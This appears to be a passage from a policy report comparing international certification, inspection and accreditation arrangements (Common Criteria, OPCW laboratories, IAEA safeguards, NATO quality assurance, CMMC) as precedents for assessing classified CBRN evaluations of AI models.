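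The Common Criteria website lists 36 members. Eighteen of them, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Qatar, can authorise certificates, while the other 18, including Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine, only accept them. China and Russia are not members. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, listed the militarisation of cyberspace as one of the obstacles to a global standard.

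Some members routinely work with state secrets. According to NSA's *Standards & Certifications*, one part of the US National Security Agency both represents the country in the arrangement and oversees evaluations of commercial products for national security systems. Sweden's representative is its Defence Materiel Administration. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre saw limited demand and thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Britain still recognises other members' certificates, so a government can use the arrangement without running its own evaluations.

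### What a certificate is worth abroad

The manufacturer writes a document stating what the product is supposed to protect and how. A licensed laboratory then tests the product and examines evidence about its design. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. (A certification body judges products, unlike an accreditation body, which judges laboratories.) Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined more evidence, including source code from level 4 upwards, but not necessarily that the product is more secure.

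Article 2 of the 2014 text limits recognition to levels 1 and 2, plus requirements on how the manufacturer fixes flaws found later, unless the certificate uses a "collaborative protection profile". This is a set of security requirements for one type of product, written by an international group of specialists. The previous text allowed recognition up to level 4, and *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's IT security agency, BSI, explains that this limit applied to some certificates until September 2017. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* advises members to treat a certificate at level 3 or higher without a collaborative profile as a level 2 certificate.

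After accepting one another's level 4 evaluations for 14 years, governments decided to accept less. One plausible reason is that results are more consistent when a shared profile specifies what every laboratory should check, while a deeper evaluation depends more on the skill of the particular laboratory. CBRN tests often depend heavily on expert judgement too, so governments might be at least as cautious about recognising them.

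### The right to refuse

Article 3 of the CCRA lets a member decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with national or international law. If a government is considering a product for a use that involves protecting classified information, it may also refuse the certificate "in respect of that application only". The same phrase appears in an earlier text of the CCRA. SOG-IS (1999), a European agreement on security certificates, also removed the duty to recognise them for such uses.

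Suppose a Korean company's firewall earns a level 4 certificate in Seoul without using a collaborative profile. A German hospital can treat this as a level 2 certificate. If the German army considers the same firewall for a network carrying classified messages, Germany can refuse to rely on the certificate and test the firewall itself. The hospital can still rely on the certificate, and Germany does not have to accuse the Korean laboratory of poor work.

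The arrangement also leaves governments free to make separate agreements about sensitive government systems. The European Union has a stricter system for encryption products that protect its classified information. The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* names a national evaluator for each product and a "second-party evaluator" from another member state. For example, BSI evaluated the German encryption device SINA L3-Box-H, the Dutch communications security agency acted as second party, and the Council approved the device in July 2014.

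This is closer to foreign assessment of a secret test than anything in the CCRA, because experts from a second state help judge a product intended for classified use. However, both states are EU members, and the information the product will protect belongs to the EU. The list also does not show how much of the first evaluator's evidence the second one saw.

Under Article 8, members should try to share all information relevant to the arrangement, but only as far as their national laws allow. A member can therefore withhold a classified file and still comply with the article. The article does not require other members to trust a result if they have not seen the evidence for it.

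The arrangement is not legally binding, and its members agree not to try to enforce it in court. A government could therefore reject a foreign certificate even without Article 3. The article is still useful because it lets a government refuse openly, for a reason all members accepted in advance, and stay in the arrangement for everything else.

### How often governments refuse

Nobody appears to publish a count of refusals under Article 3. Many would go unrecorded anyway, because a defence ministry that doubts a foreign certificate can buy another product.

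The best public evidence comes from a US programme that lets agencies protect classified information with layers of commercial products. NSA's *CSfC Components List* sets out the conditions for listing a product. A manufacturer may use a foreign laboratory, but the product cannot be listed until the evaluation is complete and the product is on the general US list of compliant products. Some security requirements that are optional for the general list are compulsory for the CSfC list. The manufacturer must also sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. NSA then considers the supply chain, foreign ownership or influence, the proposed uses and any other relevant information it has.

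Teron Labs, which is based in Australia, evaluated several products on the list, including Juniper firewalls and a Northrop Grumman program for secure connections. The United States therefore accepts foreign laboratory work as a starting point, even for classified uses, and adds its own conditions. These examples are fairly easy cases, because Australia is a close ally and both manufacturers are American. They also do not show whether the United States has ever invoked Article 3, and a government with its own list of approved products may rarely need to.

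France and Germany have shown that an agency can publish its refusals without damaging a recognition agreement. ANSSI and BSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) covers a quicker kind of evaluation, with a default of 25 person-days of laboratory work and ten more if the product relies on cryptography. It requires each agency to publish its exceptions. ANSSI and BSI's *Exemptions from Recognition* (2024) lists three for Germany and none for France. Germany does not accept certificates that use particular French methods for cloud services and mobile apps, and it has its own requirements for smart meters. All three exceptions concern national test methods, so they don't show how often secrecy is the reason for a refusal.

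### Foreign experts inside a national scheme

A country that wants other members to recognise its certificates must first let foreign experts examine its national scheme (the certification body and the rules it applies) in a "shadow certification". CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) requires at least two experts, each with two years' experience as a certifier. Other members may send observers, who can read the same documents. The applicant country pays for the team whether or not its scheme passes.

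The applicant offers at least two product evaluations that are complete or well advanced, and the team chooses one. About four weeks before the visit, the team starts reading the scheme's procedures. If the team needs information from a document the scheme cannot share, the scheme must provide the information in another form, such as a sanitised copy.

The team then has up to two weeks on site. It reads the laboratory's work plan and technical reports, the certifier's comments on them, the minutes of meetings and the scheme's internal records. If the certifier meets the laboratory's staff during the visit, the team should watch. If the laboratory cannot admit foreigners, the scheme tries to hold the meeting at its own offices.

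Some visitors may also lack permission to enter the area where the scheme's staff work. The procedure discourages splitting the team so that some members carry out checks inside while the others wait outside. Instead, the scheme must provide a private room and make its records and staff available there. This is sensible when access to the work area is more restricted than access to the records, but it would not work for a classified nuclear answer key, which could not leave the secure zone for a meeting with uncleared visitors.

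At the end, the team judges the scheme compliant, conditionally compliant or non-compliant. If the team finds problems, the applicant has 30 days to propose solutions and six months to carry them out. The members then have 75 days to vote. The decision must be unanimous, so a single member that thinks the team saw too little can keep the applicant out.

The sanitised copies are a weaker precedent for AI evaluation than they appear, because the procedure mentions them for the scheme's general documents, which the team reads before the visit. For the chosen evaluation, the team must have access to everything the scheme used in its oversight. The scheme also decides which evaluations to offer, so it can leave out any product with a sensitive government use. A scheme could hide poor work this way, but the risk is modest because the same public method applies to the products it leaves out. Good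 work on one firewall is reasonable evidence about the next, but a good biology test is much weaker evidence about a nuclear one.

The team checks only whether the laboratory's reports were good enough for the certifier to judge the evaluation. It does not repeat the laboratory's tests or independently review its work. Under the procedure, that is the role of accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. The certification body must also license each laboratory and explain how it establishes that the laboratory is secure and technically competent, and under the procedure it cannot do so merely by citing ISO/IEC 17025.

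This division of labour would cause problems in CBRN testing. Common Criteria experts can leave checking the laboratory to an accreditation assessor because that assessor can examine its methods and watch its staff. A foreign assessor could do neither properly for a classified nuclear test. Secrecy would therefore weaken any accreditation that a shadow team relied on, unless it came from a cleared assessor whom the team had some other reason to trust.

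### Higher assurance among fewer states

European governments have recognised deeper evaluations within a smaller group. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) had eight participants: France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway. Only government bodies from the European Union or the European Free Trade Association could join. Participants recognised certificates up to level 4 for products in general, and could recognise higher levels for agreed types of technology if the certification body gave further proof of its competence.

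The agreement has almost the same exception for classified uses as the CCRA. Its members, a small group of mostly allied governments, trusted one another's more demanding evaluations but still kept the right to refuse a certificate when their own secrets were involved.

For the higher levels, participants planned shared documents on particular techniques, including ways of attacking a product. Certification bodies had to apply these documents to be recognised at those levels. This part of SOG-IS is probably the most relevant to CBRN tests, because a detailed guide to breaking into a smart card could help criminals as well as laboratories. A small group of governments can develop such methods together and keep the dangerous details among themselves. But its members can check the work only because they have access to the methods, so this is not an example of governments recognising tests whose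 methods they are forbidden to see.

The EU's new scheme, EUCC, is replacing the national ones. According to the European Commission, it builds on the SOG-IS agreement and its procedures. CSEC's *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from Sweden's certification body, says that national schemes could issue no new certificates after 27 February 2026 and that private certification bodies would take over the work. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database of certificates, shows that the higher levels remain in use, with France issuing EUCC certificates at levels above 4 and 5 in May and June 2026 for chip software used in identity documents. Unlike the CCRA, the scheme is EU law, although the Cybersecurity Act behind it does not affect member states' powers over defence and national security.

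The change created a problem for the CCRA, which expects a government to carry out or supervise certification. EUCC relies mainly on accreditation, with government authorisation for the "high" assurance level. Under a compromise, a private body can put the CCRA mark on an EUCC certificate if a government agency has licensed the body and its laboratory and checked that certificate. If the agency finds a problem, the product loses the CCRA mark but keeps its EUCC certificate. According to CSEC, foreign experts who later assess the country may review at least one certificate from each private body.

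The governments in the CCRA therefore did not accept accreditation alone, even for ordinary commercial products tested by a public method. They would be unlikely to accept less for weapons-related tests of AI models. Common Criteria certificates also depend on a government's backing, so a nuclear evaluation that relies largely on the US government's word would not be unusual. But before other members recognise a country's certificates, their experts read at least one evaluation in full.

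### Does the comparison hold for CBRN tests?

In Common Criteria, the secret usually belongs to the government that receives the certificate. For example, the German army's plans for a Korean firewall may be classified, but the Korean laboratory can test the firewall, and a foreign expert can judge the test, without knowing those plans. Germany can keep its plans secret and still decide how far to rely on the certificate.

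In a classified CBRN evaluation, the government that produces the result holds the secret, which may be in the test itself. Article 3 would let another government ignore the result but would not help it check whether the result was right. Refusing recognition "in respect of that application only" would also achieve little. A firewall has many uses that involve no secrets, but an evaluation of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has little value once a government sets aside its finding on that question.

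A public method also lets a government that doubts a result repeat the test. Germany could buy the Korean firewall and have its own laboratory test it by the same rules. If Japan doubted an American nuclear evaluation of an AI model, it might get access to the model, but it would have to write its own questions because the American ones are secret. A different score might mean that either test was poor or that the two tests measured different things.

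The comparison works better for tests that contain hazardous but unclassified material. Common Criteria laboratories also handle information that could do harm, such as source code and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. Foreign experts can see it after signing nondisclosure agreements, because it generally belongs to companies that can consent to sharing it. A private evaluator could share its biology questions in the same way. Two experienced foreign specialists could spend two weeks with the complete file of one evaluation, question the graders and report to the other governments. Some of the material might still need an export licence.

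The CCRA's main lesson for classified nuclear tests is that governments can cooperate on ordinary products while keeping their most sensitive decisions to themselves. An AI arrangement could likewise leave those tests out, but doing so would be a bigger problem. A country that declines a foreign certificate for its classified network can usually test the product itself, whereas most countries have no nuclear weapon designers who could write a replacement for the American test.

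## Foreign inspectors and auditors in chemical, nuclear and defence work

Countries let some foreigners into places that hold weapons secrets. International inspectors visit chemical plants and nuclear sites, and outside auditors check factories that make parts for military aircraft. But they usually come to check something other than the secret, so the host can hide it and the inspectors or auditors can still do their work.

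### Military laboratories that accept one another's results

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. When its inspectors collect samples that need analysis elsewhere, the OPCW sends the samples to designated laboratories, which are national laboratories it has approved in advance. Many of these belong to armed forces. The list includes Britain's Porton Down, the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, and defence laboratories in China, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, and few of these governments would want to let the others' scientists into their laboratories.

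The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) gives the conditions for designation. An internationally recognised accreditation body must have accredited the laboratory to analyse chemical warfare agents under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard. The laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and its three most recent ratings must be at least two As and a B. It must normally take a test every calendar year.

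In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were temporarily suspended. These were presumably the laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones on the list that had received a C or a D since 2023. OPCW does not send real samples to a suspended laboratory.

The most recent test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples, which contained seven added chemicals, and a Spanish laboratory helped evaluate the answers. Participants get 15 days from opening the samples to reporting the result, according to a British government scientist quoted in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

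Twenty-five laboratories took the test for a rating, according to OPCW (2026). Twelve identified all seven chemicals with enough supporting data and got an A. Eight got a B for six of the seven, three got a C and two got a D. The Hungarian army's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D, because its data did not adequately support any of them. The Chinese, Iranian, Pakistani, Russian, British and American laboratories that took part all got As.

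OPCW is itself accredited by the Dutch accreditation body to run these tests. It discussed the preliminary results with the participants and gave them two weeks to comment. It then told all member states the names of the seven chemicals and each laboratory's rating. A laboratory that made a mistake must explain what caused it and what it has done about it before taking another test.

The conditions for designation do not require a foreign scientist to enter the laboratory. An accreditation assessor goes inside, and other countries can judge the laboratory by how it handles samples prepared by someone else. OPCW can therefore rely on a laboratory whose other work is secret. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the laboratories work under strict confidentiality agreements and that OPCW does not disclose which of them took part in a particular investigation.

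This is probably the most useful precedent for accrediting CBRN evaluators, because it combines ordinary accreditation with a shared test that rivals accept. But the method works only if somebody knows the right answers. The Korean laboratory knew which chemicals were in the samples because it had put them there. The organiser of a sealed test for AI evaluators would first have to get experts to agree on the right answers, and the chemistry experts who scored Mythos 5.1 did not agree. The organiser would also have to send test material abroad. That might be possible for biology and chemistry, with export licences where needed, but nobody could lawfully send nuclear weapon data to laboratories in 24 countries.

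### What a host may hide from chemical inspectors

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" by OPCW inspectors of any facility in that country, including a military base. The host must admit the inspectors but can limit what they see, an arrangement called managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rules.

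The inspectors and the host negotiate how much access the team gets. The host can clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If it does not want the inspectors to see every building, it can ask them to choose a number of buildings at random. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

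In return, the host must give as much access as it can and may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a navy is storing nerve agent in a shed that also contains a new sonar. The navy can cover the sonar with a sheet, let one inspector look in from the doorway, and agree to a surface sample that the team will test only for listed chemicals. If the inspector still doubts what is under the sheet, the navy can lift a corner. The inspector leaves with good evidence about whether the shed holds nerve agent, having learned almost nothing about the sonar.

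The inspection team may not include anyone from the country that made the accusation or the country under inspection, mainly to keep the team impartial. The OPCW also sends every member state the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors, and each state says whether it accepts them (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*). A host country therefore has some say over who might come, long before anyone requests an inspection.

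There is little evidence that these rules work in a real dispute. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which escorts OPCW inspectors at American industrial sites, says in an undated guide that no country had ever faced a challenge inspection. The convention also lets the host use managed access during routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants, which last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them.

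Accreditation could borrow two of these rules. The first is random selection, with the assessor picking file numbers before the evaluator sanitises anything, so that the evaluator could not offer only its best work. The second is the duty to offer alternative proof, which ISO/IEC 17011 lacks. If the law forbade access, the evaluator would have to offer the next best evidence and the assessor would have to record whether it was good enough, which would be more useful than a simple refusal.

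Neither rule deals with the main problem. The convention lets a host protect equipment and information "not related to chemical weapons". The inspector can ignore the sonar because it has nothing to do with the suspicion, but an assessor of a CBRN test could not ignore a hidden answer key, because the key is part of what they have to assess.

### Why nuclear inspectors count material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The great majority of states have accepted comprehensive inspections, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). Its inspectors come from many countries.

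Much of the inspectors' work resembles accounting. Under the model agreement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the state keeps records of the uranium, plutonium and thorium at each facility and reports every change. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, then verify the material's location, composition and quantity. They can watch the operator take samples and calibrate instruments, ask for duplicate samples, use their own equipment and, if the state has agreed, put seals on containers. An accreditation assessor does something fairly similar when witnessing a laboratory test.

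The state must also supply "design information" about the facility, including its general layout, the route nuclear material takes through the building, and the places where the operator measures it. During routine inspections, inspectors go only to agreed points and look at the accounting and operating records. If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask the agency to draw a special accounting boundary around it. Inspectors can then measure what goes in and what comes out without studying the step itself.

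This system was much better at checking declared material than at finding hidden material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while accepting ordinary inspections. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The protocol requires the state to declare all its nuclear fuel cycle activities and give inspectors more access so that the agency can also look for undeclared work (IAEA).

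More access made inspectors more likely to see something sensitive, so Article 7 of the protocol provides for managed access. A state can request it to prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The restrictions must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state with an enrichment plant might lead inspectors along a fixed route, cover the parts that reveal how its centrifuges work, and let the inspectors wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

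Tracking plutonium and highly enriched uranium is a good way for inspectors to find out whether a state could be making a nuclear weapon, because nobody can build one without enough of one or the other. Inspectors do not need to see weapon designs, and showing them would be dangerous because many inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons and would take the knowledge home. The United States accepted the protocol with an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance, so the agency has no right under the protocol to inspect American weapons work.

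An assessor could use similar methods to check parts of an AI evaluation, such as whether the evaluator tested the declared version of the model, asked the declared number of questions and kept every answer. But the assessor would learn very little about the quality of the questions by counting them, whereas an inspector who measures the plutonium in a store learns a lot about what its owner could build. The IAEA's experience therefore helps more with checking an evaluator's records than with checking its knowledge of weapons.

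### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but did not set up an inspectorate. Member states spent much of the 1990s studying possible inspections and negotiating a protocol to add them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

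Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear energy. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, so inspectors have no useful equivalent of counting kilograms of plutonium. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector might have to judge what people intended to do with it. That is hard to do in a short visit when much of the laboratory is covered from view.

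Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members created a working group to strengthen the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August 2026 that it had broken a 21-year deadlock, but that the convention still had no solid institutional framework (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). By then, delegates had agreed on most of their draft report, including nearly all of a passage on verification. That passage lists what future discussions might cover, so by adopting it members would be agreeing only to talk about verification, and inspectors would still be a long way off.

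UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on 7 December 2026 that the convention provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Biology therefore has no international inspectors that governments have already agreed to admit, and no treaty rules on what a host may hide from them. An accreditation body that wanted to send foreign assessors to biological evaluations would have to write its own rules.

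This may matter less than it seems, because private organisations do much of the biological testing of AI models and can usually invite a foreign assessor without a treaty. The nuclear field has a large international inspectorate, but those who run nuclear tests on AI models are far less free to show anybody the questions.

### Allied governments that check each other's purchases

NATO members often buy military equipment from one another's factories. Under an agreement called STANAG 4107, the buyer can ask the government of the factory's country to check that the factory is doing the job properly. NATO's *AQAP-2070*, which describes the procedure, calls this "mutual government quality assurance".

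If Norway orders missile parts from a factory in Italy, it tells the Italian government which requirements in the contract it is worried about, such as the welding of a fuel tank. Italian government inspectors then check the welding at the factory and report to Norway. The procedure covers only requirements that pose a risk to the buyer or that the buyer's law requires somebody to check.

NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* assigns quality assurance to the "appropriate national authority" of a member state, so Norway doesn't need to send its own inspectors into an Italian factory. The people who see the sensitive process already have their own government's permission to be there. Norway relies on them because Italy is an ally, the two governments follow a common procedure, and Italy may later want the same service from Norway.

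The American defence procurement rule *Foreign governments* requires US agencies to follow STANAG 4107 when they ask another NATO member to do quality assurance, but notes that the United States ratified the agreement with certain reservations. Some countries outside the alliance also use the procedure. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *NATO Mutual Government Quality Assurance (GQA) Process* (2025) adopts the current edition, without changes, as a Ukrainian military standard. This gives Ukraine a common way of working with NATO governments, but not a member's claim on their help.

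The arrangement would suit a private evaluator reasonably well. Britain could ask the US government to check an American company's CBRN test and specify its concerns, such as the choice of graders. The arrangement suits a government's own test much less well, because American officials who checked a nuclear test written by the Department of Energy would be checking their colleagues, while Italian inspectors are checking a manufacturer. Norway can also examine the missile parts when they arrive, and some faults will show up in use, but a government that relies on a bad nuclear evaluation might never find out that it was bad.

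### Auditors chosen for their nationality or ownership

Aircraft manufacturers have a similar problem with private suppliers. Nadcap, an industry programme run by the Performance Review Institute, audits specialised processes such as heat treatment and welding, so that several manufacturers can rely on one audit. To check whether a supplier follows its process, an auditor often has to look at drawings and instructions for real parts. American export controls may cover those documents if the parts are for a fighter jet.

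Suppliers have struggled with export controls. In 2009 the institute advertised a two-hour course on how these controls affect a Nadcap audit and what suppliers should do before and after one. Its director of global business operations said customers' comments showed "a serious lack of understanding" of the rules (Quality Digest's *ITAR/EAR Simplified for Aerospace Suppliers* (2009)).

The advertisement mentions no rule about auditors' nationality, but export law can have much the same effect as one. A supplier in Ohio would normally need a licence or an exemption to show a French auditor a drawing controlled under the ITAR. If the supplier says in advance that the work is controlled, the easiest solution is to send a US person, which excludes foreign auditors.

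The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether the department's suppliers protect sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Private companies assess many of the suppliers, and the department's 2024 rule, Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires screening of both the companies and their staff.

Everyone who takes part in one of these assessments must pass a government background investigation. Someone who is ineligible for the investigation, as many foreigners would be, can instead pass a check that the department considers equivalent, so the rule does not exclude all foreign assessors. The assessment company must also disclose its foreign interests and satisfy the government that foreign ownership, control or influence does not make it unsuitable. A well-qualified assessor could therefore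 lose the work because of who owns the company.

The rule also requires the organisation that accredits these companies to be based in the United States and its staff to pass the same investigation. Although this American security programme restricts who may do the assessments, it still requires the accrediting organisation to join the international recognition arrangement for inspection and pass a peer evaluation by foreign accreditation bodies, both within 24 months of the department's approval.

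CMMC can do this because its security requirements are public and judging an assessment mostly doesn't depend on the sensitive information itself. A peer evaluator can judge, without opening a folder of missile drawings, whether an assessor properly checked who had access to it. An AI evaluator's biology test might be reviewed the same way if the questions were not too hazardous to show to peers. For a classified nuclear test, the peer evaluator would have to see the classified material.

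### Treaty, alliance or nationality

The table compares how each arrangement gets somebody through the door.

| Arrangement | Who goes in | What they check | What the host can protect | What makes access possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated chemical laboratories | An accreditation assessor | Competence in analysing warfare agents | The laboratory's other defence work | The laboratory's own wish to be designated under a treaty |
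| Chemical inspections | International inspectors | Whether banned chemicals or activities are present | Unrelated equipment and information | Treaty duty |
| Nuclear inspections | International inspectors | Material, records and declarations | Weapon designs and sensitive processes | Treaty duty |
| Biological weapons | No standing inspectorate | Nothing routinely | Not applicable | No treaty duty to admit inspectors |
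| NATO purchases | Officials of the factory's own country | Risky parts of a contract | The factory, from foreign visitors | Alliance |
| Nadcap audits of controlled work | Usually someone who needs no export licence | Specialised manufacturing processes | Controlled drawings, from foreigners | Nationality |
| CMMC | Vetted staff of screened companies | Computer security | Most of the information that the security protects | Vetting and ownership |

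A treaty obligation is the only one of these that can get foreign inspectors into a site against its owner's wishes, and accreditation bodies cannot create one. Even governments that accepted treaty inspections kept the right to withhold weapon designs and other secrets the inspectors did not need.

When an inspector or auditor has to understand sensitive technical details, as in a missile factory, the usual solution is to send someone who is already allowed to see them. NATO does this through allied governments, and American aerospace suppliers can do it by requesting an auditor who is a US person. In both cases the foreign customer relies on someone else's inspection. The closest thing to an exception is the nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States under their 1958 agreement.

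For chemical and biological tests that contain no classified information, the OPCW's combination of accreditation and shared testing looks like a better model than any of the inspection systems. It would still require a common set of test material and governments willing to let that material cross borders. For a classified nuclear test, none of these arrangements lets a foreign assessor from outside such an agreement judge the questions.

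## Cleared domestic assessors and joint testing by governments

If a foreign assessor is not allowed to see a classified test, the simplest alternative is to have a cleared assessor from the evaluator's own country examine everything. Other governments then receive a statement of what the assessor found.

This is close to how accreditation normally works. A2LA must encourage foreign laboratories to use an accreditation body in their own economy wherever possible, and customers abroad rely on that body without sending anyone. But in ordinary accreditation, foreign peer evaluators can check the accreditation body's work.

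### From the assessor's appointment to the report

Suppose a US Department of Energy laboratory seeks accreditation for a test of whether AI models can help design a nuclear weapon, and the Japanese government wants to know if it can rely on the results.

An American accreditation body first has to find an assessor who understands weapon design, is allowed to see Restricted Data and had no part in the test. Most such people have probably worked for the department or its laboratories, so an expert from a different laboratory may be the best choice. A2LA normally sends an applicant short biographies of the proposed assessors, and the applicant can object to anyone with a conflict of interest. Here the department could also block an assessor by refusing access. The accreditation body should record whom it proposed first and tell foreign governments if the department rejected that person.

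Once inside, the assessor can complete every step of an ordinary assessment, though the notes stay in the building.

The assessor then writes a classified and an unclassified version of the findings. In the classified version, the assessor might explain why a question tests a step that would not delay a competent designer. In the unclassified version, the assessor might report only that three of 60 questions did not measure what the evaluator claimed, and that the evaluator has replaced them. At A2LA, a panel drawn from its Accreditation Council votes on each accreditation, so every member of that panel would need to be cleared to read the classified version.

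The assessor cannot release the unclassified version until a trained classification officer has removed anything that reveals a secret. That officer would probably work for the Department of Energy, which would then be editing a report on its own laboratory, and even an honest officer could remove the sentence that mattered most to Japan.

What remains can go to Tokyo like any other unclassified document, after a check for export-controlled information. The United States could also give the Japanese government a longer, classified version under the two countries' security agreement, if it contained no Restricted Data.

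### How accreditation bodies handle military laboratories

A2LA's Threat Agent Testing Laboratory programme accredits laboratories that identify chemical warfare agents and dangerous pathogens. It is open to police forces, first responders and government contractors, and covers work in the field as well as in the laboratory. The programme shows that accreditation can cover work with dangerous substances, but it is not a clear precedent for work with secret information. A2LA does not mention clearances or classified work in its public description, and it supplies the detailed requirements only on request.

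NVLAP, the US government's laboratory accreditation body, runs a programme that accredits military laboratories to test whether new warfare systems work and whether their users find them useful. It created the programme at the request of an Air Force laboratory at Beale Air Force Base in California. *NVLAP Federal Warfare System(s)* (Abiva, Angle and colleagues, 2021) requires everyone who works in the laboratory to hold the clearance the work demands. The assessor interviews staff, watches them demonstrate selected tests and reviews the safeguards for classified information.

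The assessor may bring experts from other laboratories in the programme, but those who mentored the applicant in its early days should not take part. This is a sensible way to use a small pool of cleared specialists, and an assessor of a nuclear evaluator could do the same.

The programme is less helpful on assessors and proficiency tests. Its rules for the on-site visit do not specify what clearance the assessor needs. It accredits a laboratory's process rather than its work on any specific technology, so an assessor does not have to judge a new radar's design to check that the laboratory set clear pass criteria and applied them. Each laboratory plans its own proficiency tests. Abiva and colleagues recommend comparing laboratories once there is more than one, but this is much weaker than the OPCW's compulsory tests.

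British accreditation also covers some secret work. UKAS has accredited a private company in Gloucester for TEMPEST testing, which checks whether computers, printers and other equipment leak information through stray electrical signals. The company tests to a NATO standard whose details are not public. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the company names the standard and its three protection levels, but gives no limits and refers customers to the laboratory to confirm what it can test. UKAS can therefore publish the scope of an accreditation without disclosing the test method. The schedule does not record who assessed the company or what clearance they held. UKAS also accredited four weapons testing sites in 2021, including the Ministry of Defence ranges at Shoeburyness, according to ADS Advance's *QinetiQ run weapons testing sites accredited by UKAS* (2021).

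Aldermaston, where Britain designs and makes its nuclear warheads, has a UKAS accreditation too. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the site covers only the sampling, counting and identification of asbestos. UKAS can leave details out of its register for security reasons, so the site may hold other accreditations. But there is no public evidence that an accreditation body has ever assessed anyone's knowledge of nuclear weapon design.

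### Research centres as independent testers

NSA helps write the classified cybersecurity benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, and its director decides which models meet them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that when one agency both sets and applies the standard, no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The agency might delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Developers also cannot tell whether it treats them all alike, which gives them a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

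Liu wants the Defense Department to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are usually run by universities or nonprofits, and many already do classified work. Liu names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. The proposal also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), and would work like this:

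1. The agencies named in the order write the benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report, which finds for each standard that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

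Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The division of labour is modelled on FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write the security report and government officials decide whether to accept the risk.

This would be an improvement, and the "undetermined" verdict is a particularly good idea because it lets a tester admit that a test was inconclusive. But the centres would be doing an evaluator's job, applying the benchmarks to models. An accreditation assessor would have to check whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, and none of the five steps includes that check.

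The centres would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so a developer cannot buy influence over them. But Liu chose four centres sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and they must fully disclose their activities to their sponsors. A foreign government that suspected the department of wanting a particular result would have little reason to find these centres reassuring.

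The idea could be adapted to nuclear tests, since national laboratories such as Sandia are also federally funded centres. Weapon scientists at one laboratory could examine a test written at another. They would be well placed to find technical errors, though the Department of Energy would still oversee both laboratories.

### What a sanitised report can contain

However good the assessor, foreign governments will mostly see a sanitised report, though it can still contain a surprising amount of information. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests of AI models, developed after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, so not all of them apply to every test. For example, a test graded only by people can skip the three criteria on automated grading.

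The standard does not cover nuclear tests, but most of its criteria would make sense for them. The last two columns of this table are a judgement about how each group would fare if the test were classified.

| Group | Criteria | What a sanitised report could include | What it might have to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The capability and the threat, in outline | The example question and answer; sometimes the danger threshold |
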